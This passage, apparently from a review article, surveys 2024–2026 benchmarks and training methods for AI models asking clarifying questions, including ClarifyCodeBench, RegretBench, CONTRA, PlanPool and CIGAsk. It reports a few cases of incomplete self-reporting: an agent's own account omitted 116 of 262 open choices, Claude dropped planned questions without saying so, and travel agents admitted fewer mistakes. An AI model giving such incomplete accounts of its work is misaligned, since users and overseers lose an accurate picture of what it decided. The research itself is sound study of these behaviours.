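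The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The best score was 91% to 94% on the maths word problems, depending on the style of prompt, but only 50% on the logic puzzles and 47% on the planning problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one complete version of every logic puzzle, yet chose the right question for only 37% of them. Each complete puzzle had a true-or-false answer, so some of those solutions may have been lucky guesses. On the planning problems, it chose the right question 47% of the time overall and 54% of the time on those it could solve.

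Skill at solving problems correlated only weakly with skill at choosing questions, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.40 across the four sets of problems, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation between noticing that something was missing and identifying what it was ranged from 0.09 to 0.29. A model that gets better at noticing gaps may therefore still ask about the wrong thing.

The effect of size was mixed. In the Gemma 2 family, the 27-billion-parameter model chose the right question more often than the 9-billion-parameter model on maths word problems (71% against 41%) and slightly more often on logic puzzles (29% against 26%). On planning problems it did worse (8% against 14%).

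In practice, an assistant has to write its own questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing one to three details from each of 419 programming tasks. At each turn, a model could ask one question or submit its program. A perfect model would ask 1.65 questions per task on average. The last column below is a score from 0 to 1 for asking about the removed details early and avoiding other questions. The score is flawed because a model that stops after one good question gets full marks, even if two more details are missing. GPT-5 ran with reasoning and the other models without it.

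| Model | Complete tasks solved | Questions per task | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 1.54 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 2.22 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 1.26 | 0.22 |

Programming ability hardly predicts the question score. GPT-4o was the weakest at programming and GPT-5 the strongest, but their question scores were about the same. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved slightly more of the complete tasks and asked slightly fewer questions, but its question score stayed at 0.12.

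Models were better at asking about an isolated detail, such as the number of decimal places to print, than about a rule that governs how the program works. When the missing detail was how to compare items or break ties, no model without reasoning asked the right question more than 12.5% of the time. Tasks with several missing details were harder still, and when two were missing, no model asked about both in more than 8% of cases. The test may be too strict, because Fang and colleagues listed one question for each removed detail, and a model that asked anything else was told there was no ambiguity, even if its question was reasonable.

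*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. It tested eleven programming agents on 750 problems, each in three defective versions: one without the goal, one without some technical conditions, and one with a vague word in place of a precise term. GPT5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing conditions, more than any other agent, in an average of 1.5 turns. Claude Opus 4.1 obtained 93% in 1.9 turns. The much older CodeLlama-70B obtained 39%.

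The results only partly support the abstract's description of GPT5-Coder as a strong programmer with weak communication skills. Over a whole conversation, its questions covered 53% of the users' main intentions, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT5-Coder also tended to put several questions into one message, so it may have needed fewer turns without asking fewer questions.

The instructions may explain much of the difference between the two benchmarks. ClarEval's instructions encourage agents to ask questions, whereas ClarifyCodeBench's direct the model to submit a program unless it finds an ambiguity. The programming tool that runs the model also matters. In ClarEval, GPT-5 obtained 75% of the missing conditions in OpenAI's Codex and 40% in Aider.

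### Questions that users can answer

A question can concern the right detail and still fail because the user doesn't know the answer. Someone who reports a software fault can usually copy an error message but is unlikely to know the state of the program's cache. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined which details help an agent fix the fault and which details users can supply.

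Researchers removed different kinds of information from 500 fault reports and had an agent attempt 700 of the resulting versions. The agent fixed 43.8% of the faults with the full reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones. Information about the error itself, such as an error message, had the strongest link with success, followed by instructions for making the change and then a description of the correct behaviour. The margins of error overlap, so this order is only a rough guide.

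Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that what people leave out is often not what the agent most needs. That conclusion is shaky because the paper's table and text are inconsistent. The table lists error information as the most common omission, missing from 65% of badly incomplete reports, but the text gives that figure for the correct behaviour. If the table is right, people most often leave out the information that is most useful to the agent.

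To find out what makes a question answerable, the researchers compared questions by GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano with the full reports. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer but the incomplete one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user could see or do, such as copying an error message, giving a version number or running a particular command. Unanswerable ones were more often about the program's internal workings. Real users may know more than they wrote in the report, or may have forgotten some of it.

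As the agent asked more questions, its success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. Extra questions can therefore take up the user's time without improving the result. The researchers also suggest that useless replies may distract the agent.

They then trained CLARITI, the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier that asked 3.0 questions per task. Its training rewarded questions that were new, specific to the report, answerable and about the kinds of detail most closely linked to success. The table compares it with the two GPT-5 models on 250 incomplete reports. The last column shows the gain in success divided by the number of questions per task.

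| Who asked | Questions per task | Faults fixed | Gain per question, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% | |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% | 2.6 |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% | 4.8 |

GPT-5 asked about as many questions as GPT-5 nano, but its questions were nearly twice as useful. The same agent did the programming each time, so GPT-5's skill at fixing faults cannot explain the difference. A larger model can therefore ask better questions without asking fewer. Both models were told to write questions, so the comparison doesn't show how often either would have asked unprompted.

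CLARITI improved on GPT-5 mainly by asking about different things. 26% of its questions were about the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Only 37% of each model's questions were answerable, but rewarding answerability still mattered in training. When the researchers left it out of the reward, the agent fixed 24.4% of the faults, barely more than with no questions. GPT-5 was still better at spotting gaps that required a deep understanding of the code.

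### Checking whether an answer would change the program

In programming, a model can test a question before asking it, by writing the program that would follow from each answer. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, do this without any extra training:

1. The model writes a wide range of possible questions and gives each two plausible answers.
2. It discards questions that have nothing to do with the program's behaviour or that the request already answers.
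3. It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs, at least seven of them.
4. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, most programs for the first answer agree on one result and most programs for the second agree on another.
5. It asks the remaining questions one at a time, up to five, and drops any that earlier replies have settled.

An older method, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs from the original request and asks a question when they behave differently. But programs, like answers, can differ because some contain mistakes. CONTRA reduces this problem by comparing groups of programs that differ in one assumption.

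Fang and colleagues tested both methods on the tasks from ClarifyCodeBench and added 80 complete tasks to catch unnecessary questions. The next table gives the precision and recall of the questions, defined as for Ask-F1.

| Model | Precision, model alone | Recall, model alone | Precision, CONTRA | Recall, CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21% | 14% | 36% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 15% | 50% | 37% |
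| Grok 4.5 | 42% | 16% | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 32% | 59% | 44% |

The first two rows offer unusually direct evidence on whether stronger models ask fewer and better questions, because both models come from OpenAI and had the same prompt. GPT-5.5 is newer and larger than GPT-5-mini. On their own, the two models found about the same share of the missing details. Judging from the precision figures, GPT-5-mini asked about 480 questions and GPT-5.5 about 180. GPT-5.5 therefore asked far fewer useless questions, but it still guessed at about 85% of the missing details.

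CONTRA more than doubled the share of details that GPT-5.5 asked about, while the model's precision fell only moderately. Some of the improvement comes from the check that runs the programs. Without it, GPT-5-mini's precision dropped from 36% to 28%, but its recall rose from 35% to 39%, so the check also rejected some good questions. A question passes the check if its answers change one result on one input, whether or not the user would care about the difference.

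The same idea can help after the program is finished. Fang and colleagues built a version for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that reviews the agent's work and lists choices the request had left open. On 40 small tasks it reported 262 such choices. The agent's own account of its work omitted 116 of them, so a user who relied on that account would not have known to question them.

Better questions led to only slightly better programs. GPT-5.5 produced a correct program for 62.5% of the incomplete tasks when it chose its own questions and 64.6% with CONTRA. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 56.1% and 57.3%. The models already guessed many of the missing details correctly, and they sometimes wrote an incorrect program even when they had the right answer.

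## Using the reply and knowing when to stop

A well-chosen question helps only if the assistant uses the reply, and the reply can change what it should ask next. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants a museum's artefacts ranked by how urgently they need care. The agent explores the database and plans five questions, the first about which score to use. The user chooses an index of conservation priority, so the agent drops its second question, which mattered only for a different score. It then learns that no column holds the index, so it adds a question about the formula.

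After each reply, an assistant has to update its understanding of the request and decide whether to ask again or act. It can fail by sticking to its first guess, losing track of earlier requirements, asking about something the user has already settled, or acting while an important choice is still open.

### Holding on to the first guess

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a wrong guess can still affect an assistant's answer after the user has clearly corrected it. A user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes this means a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the reassuring tone it chose for the board.

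Two Gemini models received the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when it followed a vague request. The lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 55.4% to 45.7%. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as common in code as in writing, probably because an early assumption shapes the whole structure of a program. On coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases but changed their work in only 86.4%.

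In a small follow-up test, telling the model to discard its assumptions and start again raised success from 17.5% to 27.5%. In another, settling the ambiguity before writing the answer removed all measured traces of the wrong reading. In the rule for deciding when to ask, r (the chance of a right result after a reply) is therefore higher if the assistant asks before it starts work. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, and some of the difference between the two orders may come from models giving more weight to whatever they read last.

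Newer models have the same weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models complete instructions, then had a simulated user reveal the same instructions piece by piece. On a 0-to-1 scale, scores fell by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.16 for Grok 4.5, 0.19 for GPT-4o, 0.21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.22 for Qwen3-14B. The two newest models lost the least, but Grok lost more than Luna despite having the highest score with complete instructions.

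The models' own earlier replies caused part of the loss. The researchers replayed the conversations with the same user messages but replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong result, this turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Some earlier replies therefore help, so deleting them all is too crude a remedy. Training may work better, since *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that it can largely close the gap for requests that arrive in pieces.

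A model can also mishandle a reply in more ordinary ways. In tests with simulated apps, Chen and colleagues found that some agents followed the user's answer but forgot a requirement from the original request. Others asked several questions in one message and then matched the answers to the wrong questions. Combining questions may save the user an interruption, but it makes this error possible.

Su and Healey (*Clarification Is Not Enough*, 2026) tried to separate the decision to ask from the use of the reply. They trained two small models on conversations about company finances. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards, Llama 3 8B asked for it on 68% of ambiguous questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 71%. But when they asked, Llama's final answers were right only 28% of the time and Qwen's only 18%. Su and Healey conclude that using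 the reply is now the main obstacle. They may be overstating this, because the simulated user answered "irrelevant" to any clarifying question that missed the point, so some of the wrong answers resulted from bad questions.

### Scoring the whole conversation

Ta and colleagues built RegretBench to score questioning, updating and stopping together. Each request has several possible meanings, and the benchmark secretly selects one. For example, a user who asks about the main actors in the film *Red Dust* could mean any of several films with that title. The model can take up to five turns to ask questions in its own words. A program works out which detail each question is about, such as the film's year, and a simulated user replies. The conversation then receives a reward:

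reward = (1 if the model settles on the right meaning, otherwise 0) − cost − penalties

The penalty grows with the number of tokens the assistant writes. The assistant is also penalized for asking questions that do not help separate the possible meanings, for asking questions after the meaning is clear, and for failing to answer within the limit. It is penalized even when the user's reply is vague or contradictory, which may not be the assistant's fault.

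Regret is the difference between the model's reward and that of a reference planner, a program that is given the possible meanings and the details that separate them. Judging by the published figures, the planner earns almost the maximum reward of 1. No model could match that, because it would have to work out the possible meanings itself and put its questions into words. Regret is therefore useful for comparing models but is a poor measure of how far they are from the best achievable performance.

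The table shows results for about 6,300 factual questions with a cooperative user. Another model, K2-V2, almost never asked clarifying questions and found the right meaning 39% of the time, which is a rough estimate of how often guessing succeeds.

| Model | Reasoning | Questioning turns | Right meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 1.38 | 84% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | off | 1.63 | 75% | 0.49 |
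| Llama 4 Maverick | off | 1.63 | 77% | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | off | 2.14 | 80% | 0.44 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | on | 1.15 | 80% | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | off | 1.39 | 80% | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | on | 1.07 | 71% | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | off | 0.96 | 64% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | on | 1.06 | 73% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | off | 1.16 | 75% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 | off | 1.20 | 79% | 0.66 |
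| K2-Think V2 | on | 4.08 | 74% | −4.24 |

In both the Gemini and Llama pairs, the larger model asked less and gained more from each turn. Assuming that guessing succeeds 39% of the time, each turn raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate by about 32 percentage points and Flash-Lite's by about 22. In the Llama pair, the gains were about 23 points for Maverick and about 19 for the smaller Scout.

On average, Scout asked half a question more than Maverick, and its accuracy was two percentage points higher. By the rule for deciding when to ask, its extra questions are worthwhile only if answering one burdens the user less than about 4% as much as a wrong answer would. If each question takes three minutes to answer, a wrong answer would have to waste more than about 75 minutes for the extra questions to be worthwhile. Scout would therefore be the better choice for a user with a lot at stake, even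 though its reward is lower.

Gemini Pro asked a quarter of a question less than Flash-Lite on average and was right nine points more often, but Pro ran with reasoning and Flash-Lite without it. With reasoning turned on, Grok asked about a quarter of a question less but its success did not change, while Qwen's success rose by seven points. Reasoning could therefore account for much of Pro's lead, although DeepSeek did slightly worse with it on.

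GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that does not reason before answering, earned almost exactly the same reward as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was right less often but wrote less and incurred fewer penalties. So a newer model is not always better at clarification, at least on short factual questions.

### What the reward counts

The cost term is a poor measure of the user's time. It penalizes a long question more than a short one, even if the user can answer the long one with one word but has to look through old emails to answer the short one. K2-Think's reward is very low almost entirely because of this term. Its penalty per turn was more than ten times GPT-4.1's, perhaps because the benchmark counted its reasoning as well as its questions.

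A rough check is to replace the penalties with a deduction of 0.1 for each questioning turn, the ratio of a three-minute question to a 30-minute mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro still comes first, with 0.70, and Maverick stays slightly ahead of Scout. K2-Think rises to 0.34 but still has the lowest score, while K2-V2, which asked hardly any questions, gets 0.39. K2-Think's questions would therefore not have been worth asking even without a penalty for the number of words it used.

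How RegretBench selects the hidden meaning matters more for comparing stronger and weaker models. It makes every possible meaning equally likely. In real use, most people who ask about a film may mean the latest version, and a model that knows this can often answer without asking. Ta and colleagues also removed requests with one dominant meaning, such as what Neymar is known for. These choices prevent a model from doing well by guessing what users usually mean, which is one of the main ways a stronger model could need fewer questions. So the lower counts for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Maverick are more likely to come from better questions and earlier stopping than from better guesses about users.

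Performance also depended on the kind of request. Grok 4.1 Fast earned a slightly higher reward than Maverick and Qwen on the factual questions, but it came last when these three of the models tried to work out which product a shopper wanted, using 377 requests from a product-search dataset. Grok took 2.9 turns on average and earned −0.06, compared with 2.4 turns and 0.47 for Maverick and 2.1 turns and 0.43 for Qwen.

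### Vague, contradictory and uncooperative users

Ta and colleagues also had the simulated user reply vaguely or contradict itself. With a vague user, Qwen 3.5 Flash took 1.98 turns instead of 1.07, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. With a contradictory user, it took 2.33 turns and again succeeded 67% of the time. Maverick's turns rose from 1.63 to 2.03 with the vague user and 2.47 with the contradictory one, but its success rate stayed at about 77%. A model can therefore need more questions because of the user, and asking them may keep its results from getting worse.

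In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with six kinds of user. They wrote or collected 1,020 ambiguous requests and continued each in six ways, one for each kind of user. One user answers precisely and another refuses to answer. The other four reply vaguely, go off topic, contradict themselves or state something false. At each turn, the model must either ask a question or answer the request. Answering counts as correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking another question counts as correct after the other four kinds of reply, which the table groups as poor replies.

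| Model | Answered after a precise reply | Answered after a refusal | Asked again after a poor reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 44% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 39% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 73% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94% | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 41% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 15% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 36% | 94% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that larger models are consistently more robust. Averaged over the six users, accuracy rose from 71% to 77% with the larger Llama model and from 58% to 75% with the larger Qwen model. The larger Llama was better at answering after a precise reply and at persisting after a poor one, which suggests better judgment. The larger Qwen improved mostly by asking more questions, but its accuracy fell slightly after precise replies and by 13 points after refusals.

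Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most persistent with difficult users, but they often kept asking when they already had what they needed. Claude asked again after 63% of precise replies. Gemini asked again after 85% of refusals, which would annoy a user who has just told it to get on with the task. The benchmark does not account for how serious a mistake would be.

Accuracy also fell as conversations went on, from an average of 77% on the first turn to 54% on the second and 49% on the third. Every request on the first turn needed a question. On the second turn, a model that always asked would have been right about two thirds of the time, and none of the ten models did better than that. The third turn included only the four kinds of difficult user, so the longer conversation may not be the only cause of the last drop. Three models, including Gemini and Claude, did better on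 the third turn than on the second.

The larger models' scores fell less over the three turns. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 83% to 62%, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 53% to 22%. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 79% to 37%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 87% to 21%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the paper's two sets of results conflict. Llama 3.1 8B averages 71% when the results are split by user, but scores no more than 53% on any turn.

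A better procedure helped small models more than extra size did. Luo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B list what information was still missing and predict the type of user before deciding whether to ask. Both models reached 88%, and their accuracy after refusals rose above 80%. But the procedure used the same six user categories as the test, so it might help less with real people.

Agents also complete fewer tasks when users are difficult. In *CRAB-Bench* (Wang, Sivaraman and Li, 2026), agents booked trips for a simulated user who replied briefly and revealed many requirements only when asked. Success rates were lower than with an ordinary simulated user, falling from 75% to 61% for DeepSeek V3.2, from 64% to 44% for GLM-5, from 52% to 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45% to 20% for Qwen3 Coder Next. DeepSeek V3.2, which did best with the ordinary user, also had the smallest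 drop.

Agents with the difficult user were about twice as likely to book something and then cancel it, though this remained rare. They also admitted fewer mistakes. The researchers suggest that the agents acted on incomplete requirements and then undid the result instead of asking first. Impatient users did not reduce success, perhaps because these users said plainly when something was wrong.

All of these users were language models, and the choice of model can change the result. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent's average score ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 depending on which model played the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that agents caused a larger share of failures with simulated users than with people, who more often misunderstood the agent or followed only part of its instructions. Real users' replies may leave more for the agent to work out, as in the planning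 tasks where people rejected a plan without saying what was wrong with it.

### Stopping too early

In the study with the museum example, Li and colleagues examined why agents stop asking questions. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 vague requests for information from a database, which it had to turn into SQL queries. It could explore the database and question a simulated user. They kept only tasks that Claude could solve when given every answer at the start.

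On the first set of 171 tasks, BIRD-Lite, requests had an average of 3.6 ambiguities. Claude wrote a correct query for 23% of requests when it had to answer immediately and 74% when it could explore and ask questions. It asked an average of 2.3 questions before stopping. In 40% of tasks, it didn't ask about every ambiguity but still wrote a correct query, and in another 17% it didn't ask about every ambiguity and its query was wrong.

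Forcing Claude to ask more questions improved its queries, but at a falling rate. It was right on 65% of tasks when told to ask two questions and 89% when told to ask ten, an average gain of about three percentage points per extra question. When told to ask ten, it asked about 9.5 per task. Of these, 4.8 were about known ambiguities, 2.9 were about points that did not matter, and 1.8 were questions the user could not answer. Since there were only 3.6 ambiguities per task, some of the 4.8 must have been about the same ambiguity.

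Claude also did worse when told to ask two questions than when it decided how many to ask and averaged 2.3, probably because some requests need more questions than others.

Giving Claude all the information about the database at the start did not help it decide when to stop asking questions. It asked slightly fewer questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 70%.

Claude often identified the questions it should ask but did not ask them all. When told to plan its questions, it planned 4.1 per task and asked 3.3. After a few replies, it became confident enough to write the query and dropped the rest without saying so. Li and colleagues therefore built PlanPool, which keeps the planned questions in a separate list. The agent can add or remove questions, but it cannot submit a query until the list is empty. The table compares the three approaches on BIRD-Lite and on BIRD-Full, a second set of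 225 tasks.

| Tasks and method | Questions per task | Ambiguities asked about | Correct queries | Correct, with every ambiguity asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD-Lite, no plan | 2.3 | 73.9% | 74.3% | 33.9% |
| BIRD-Lite, plan in the prompt | 3.3 | 80.8% | 79.5% | 42.1% |
| BIRD-Lite, PlanPool | 4.2 | 87.5% | 81.3% | 49.1% |
| BIRD-Full, no plan | 2.0 | 68.6% | 67.1% | 31.6% |
| BIRD-Full, plan in the prompt | 2.9 | 78.8% | 69.8% | 45.8% |
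| BIRD-Full, PlanPool | 3.6 | 84.6% | 67.1% | 48.0% |

On BIRD-Lite, PlanPool asked 1.9 extra questions and scored seven points higher than with no plan, but most of that gain came from the plan alone. On BIRD-Full, it asked 1.6 extra questions per task without increasing the number of correct queries, so judged only by the result, those questions wasted the user's time.

They did leave more decisions to the user. With PlanPool, Claude both asked about every ambiguity and produced a correct query in 48% of the BIRD-Full tasks, up from 32%. This may matter if the user plans to run the query again, because a query based on a guess may return the right rows today but the wrong ones when the data change. Guessing may be the better choice for a query that someone will run once and check.

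The study tested only one model, so it cannot show whether stronger models stop asking questions at better times. It does show that a model released in May 2026 could identify a useful question, plan to ask it and then not ask it.

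## Training models to ask well

Claude and some other models ask clarifying questions less often than they could, and several research groups attribute this to how developers train them.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Developers usually train chat models partly on people's preferences. A rater reads a conversation, compares several next replies and picks the best one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because the rater never sees how the conversation would continue after one. An answer looks complete even if it rests on a guess. If a user asks about "football" and the model answers about the sport the rater also has in mind, the rater will see nothing wrong with the answer.

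Agents face another pressure because their training often rewards them for finishing the task. Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics* describes current research on agents as rewarding autonomous problem solving. Rewarding good results could in principle teach a model to ask, since replies improve results. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model that answered questions about company finances and could question a simulated user. When they rewarded only the final answer, the model learned to ask for clarification on just 8.7% of the ambiguous queries. This is probably partly because the model never asked anything at the start, and training can only reinforce what a model tries.

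Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models tend to answer rather than ask in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. They took 250 real requests to a commercial assistant and wrote two vaguer versions of each, one that leaves out what the user wants done and one that also leaves out most of the details. For example, a request for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications becomes "Help me work on this article". The table shows how often each model's first reply was a question.

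| Model | Goal hidden | Goal and details hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Two people judged 100 of the vague requests and thought that 96% to 100% of them called for a question. They could also see the complete versions, so they knew what was missing. People who saw only the vague versions might have asked less often, but surely more than 2% of the time.

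A prompt that encouraged questions raised Qwen3.5-27B's ask rates to 38% and 47%. The researchers conclude that training had suppressed an ability the model already had. However, with the same prompt the model also asked questions about 43% of the complete requests, so the prompt did not make it better at telling when to ask.

### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to rate a question only after the user has replied and the model has answered:

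1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same query.
2. Several simulated users, each with a different reading of the query, reply to every question.
3. The model answers each user in the light of the reply.
4. Each question scores the share of users who got the answer they wanted, and the direct answer scores the share it satisfies without any exchange. If they tie, the direct answer wins.
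5. Training makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring replies.

If one user says "football" to mean soccer and another uses it to mean American football, a model can satisfy both by asking which sport they mean, but giving both the same direct answer can satisfy only one.

The study trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 search queries, scoring how well the models' answers matched the ones users wanted. Models that always asked a question scored 33 to 37 out of 100 with this training, and 28 to 31 when a standard reward model, built from ratings of single replies, had judged the questions instead. Models that always answered directly scored 21 to 25.

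For all three models, the improvement over the standard reward model was larger on clear queries than on ambiguous ones, which is odd because a clear query leaves nothing to clarify. The simulated users knew the right answer, so their replies may have contained hints, even though the researchers discarded replies that stated it outright. No human raters took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would rate questions more favourably if they saw the whole exchange.

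The method was better at teaching models what to ask than when to ask. When Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, it asked 12% of the time before training and 56% after, but its choices after training matched human labels of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time. Asking at random at the same rate would have matched them 52.1% of the time.

### Separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask

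Li, Wu and Meng's system, CIGAsk, treats these as two skills and rewards each separately. It starts with a model trained on about 1,300 example conversations, but that training alone did not get the model to ask any questions in the tests. The model then makes five attempts at each query, with up to three questions per attempt. Each attempt can earn three kinds of reward, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

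The final answer gets a score from 0 to 1, based on how many words it shares with the correct answer. Each question also gets a score, based on how much the user's reply helps. To measure this, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply in the conversation and again with the reply deleted. The gain is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, as in Deng and colleagues' measure, except that these are probabilities of the correct answer instead of the user's goal.

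The reward is 0.3 times this gain, within fixed limits. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. If the model asks which year the user means, and the reply raises the probability of the right figure from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is about 1.1 and the reward is 0.33. If the model asks for "more context", the user just repeats the request, and the reward is close to zero.

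The third reward depends on whether the training data labels the query as ambiguous. On an ambiguous query, the model gets 0.3 for asking and −0.3 for answering without asking. On a clear query, it gets −0.3 for asking and 0 for answering directly. The scheme leans towards asking because training compares attempts at the same query, and asking scores 0.6 more than guessing on an ambiguous query but only 0.3 less than answering on a clear one.

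The table shows the results when the researchers removed the reward for the user's reply (gain), the reward based on ambiguity (bonus), or both. The test had 1,952 queries about company finances.

| Rewards besides the one for the answer | Asked, ambiguous queries | Asked, clear queries | Answer score | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and bonus | 87% | 26% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
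| Gain only | 17% | 4% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Bonus only | 76% | 17% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The bonus mostly determines how often the model asks, and the gain reward makes its questions more useful. Removing the bonus also roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. In one common failure, the model wrote a question and then guessed a plausible answer itself, without waiting for the user.

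Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. The fully trained model asked for clarification on 26% of the clear queries, so about three in five of the queries it asked about were clear. The method doesn't always lead to so many unnecessary questions. A version built on Gemma 2 9B asked for clarification on 81% of the ambiguous queries and only 3% of the clear ones.

The smaller differences in the table may not be reliable, since the researchers trained each version only once. When they set the bonus to 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.3, the answer score was 0.70, lower than with no bonus. The changes in ask rate are much too large to dismiss as variation between training runs.

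### Comparing a question with carrying on

A reply to a clarifying question can make the right answer more likely and still be useless, if the model would have reached that answer without it. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the task several times from the same point in a conversation. In some runs the agent asks a particular question, while in the others it continues as it sees fit and can still ask questions of its own.

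value of the question = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

A question's value is the agent's success rate after asking it minus its success rate after carrying on without asking. If the agent succeeds in three of four runs after asking and two of four after carrying on, the question is worth 0.25. This is the value used in the rule for deciding when to ask, measured on the agent that will use the reply. A small controller learns to predict this value, and in the tests the agent asks the controller's best question only if that question's predicted value is above zero.

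The value of asking changes during training because the agent gets better both at using replies and at managing without them. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early on and trained only the agent, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests. A rule for asking that works for one model may therefore work less well for its successor.

With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten tests. It raised success on travel planning from 27% without training to 64%, compared with 50% for the best alternative method. It also raised accuracy at judging whether instructions were complete from 66% to 84%. In several other tests, CLEAT led the best alternative by about one point, less than the variation between training runs. On retail tasks, a reward based on Deng and colleagues' measure of information gain reached 18%, no better than the 21% without training, whereas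 CLEAT reached 33%.

Huang and colleagues also trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One of the tests, AskMind, consists of requests with missing information. Accuracy rose with model size, but the 4-billion model had the highest coverage, the share of tasks in which the conversation settled every missing point. That model answered 48% of the requests correctly and settled every point in 35%, so it answered at least 13% correctly without settling everything. The largest model may have been better at guessing what it hadn't asked about. If so, its users would get more correct answers but make fewer of the decisions behind them.

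### What training adds and what size adds

Zhang, Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on conversations they had mapped out in advance. At each point, another model that knew the hidden details proposed several questions, a simulated user replied, and the researchers recorded which details each reply revealed. They scored each question on how many details it obtained immediately and how good the answers were that later conversations led to, then subtracted a penalty for each turn. Qwen3.5-27B then learned to favour the higher-scoring questions.

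After training, the model asked clarifying questions on about 88% of requests with a hidden goal and 91% of those that also had hidden details, up from about 2%. It asked them on only about 5% of complete requests. Most of this change did not need the elaborate reward, since a version trained only to imitate the best conversations asked on 82% of requests with a hidden goal, 86% of those that also had hidden details, and 6% of complete requests.

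The final answers also matched the user's wishes better, with scores on a 0-to-1 scale rising from 0.49 to 0.64 when the goal was hidden and from 0.38 to 0.67 when details were hidden too. But the score also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where the model seldom asked anything, so some of the improvement must come from the model learning to write answers that cover more of the request.

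The same training raised Llama 3.1 8B's ask rates from about 1% to 77% and 82%, far above those of any untrained model in the study, including GPT-5.4. But its questions uncovered only 0.37 to 0.43 hidden details per turn, compared with 0.76 to 0.87 for the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The two models come from different developers, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

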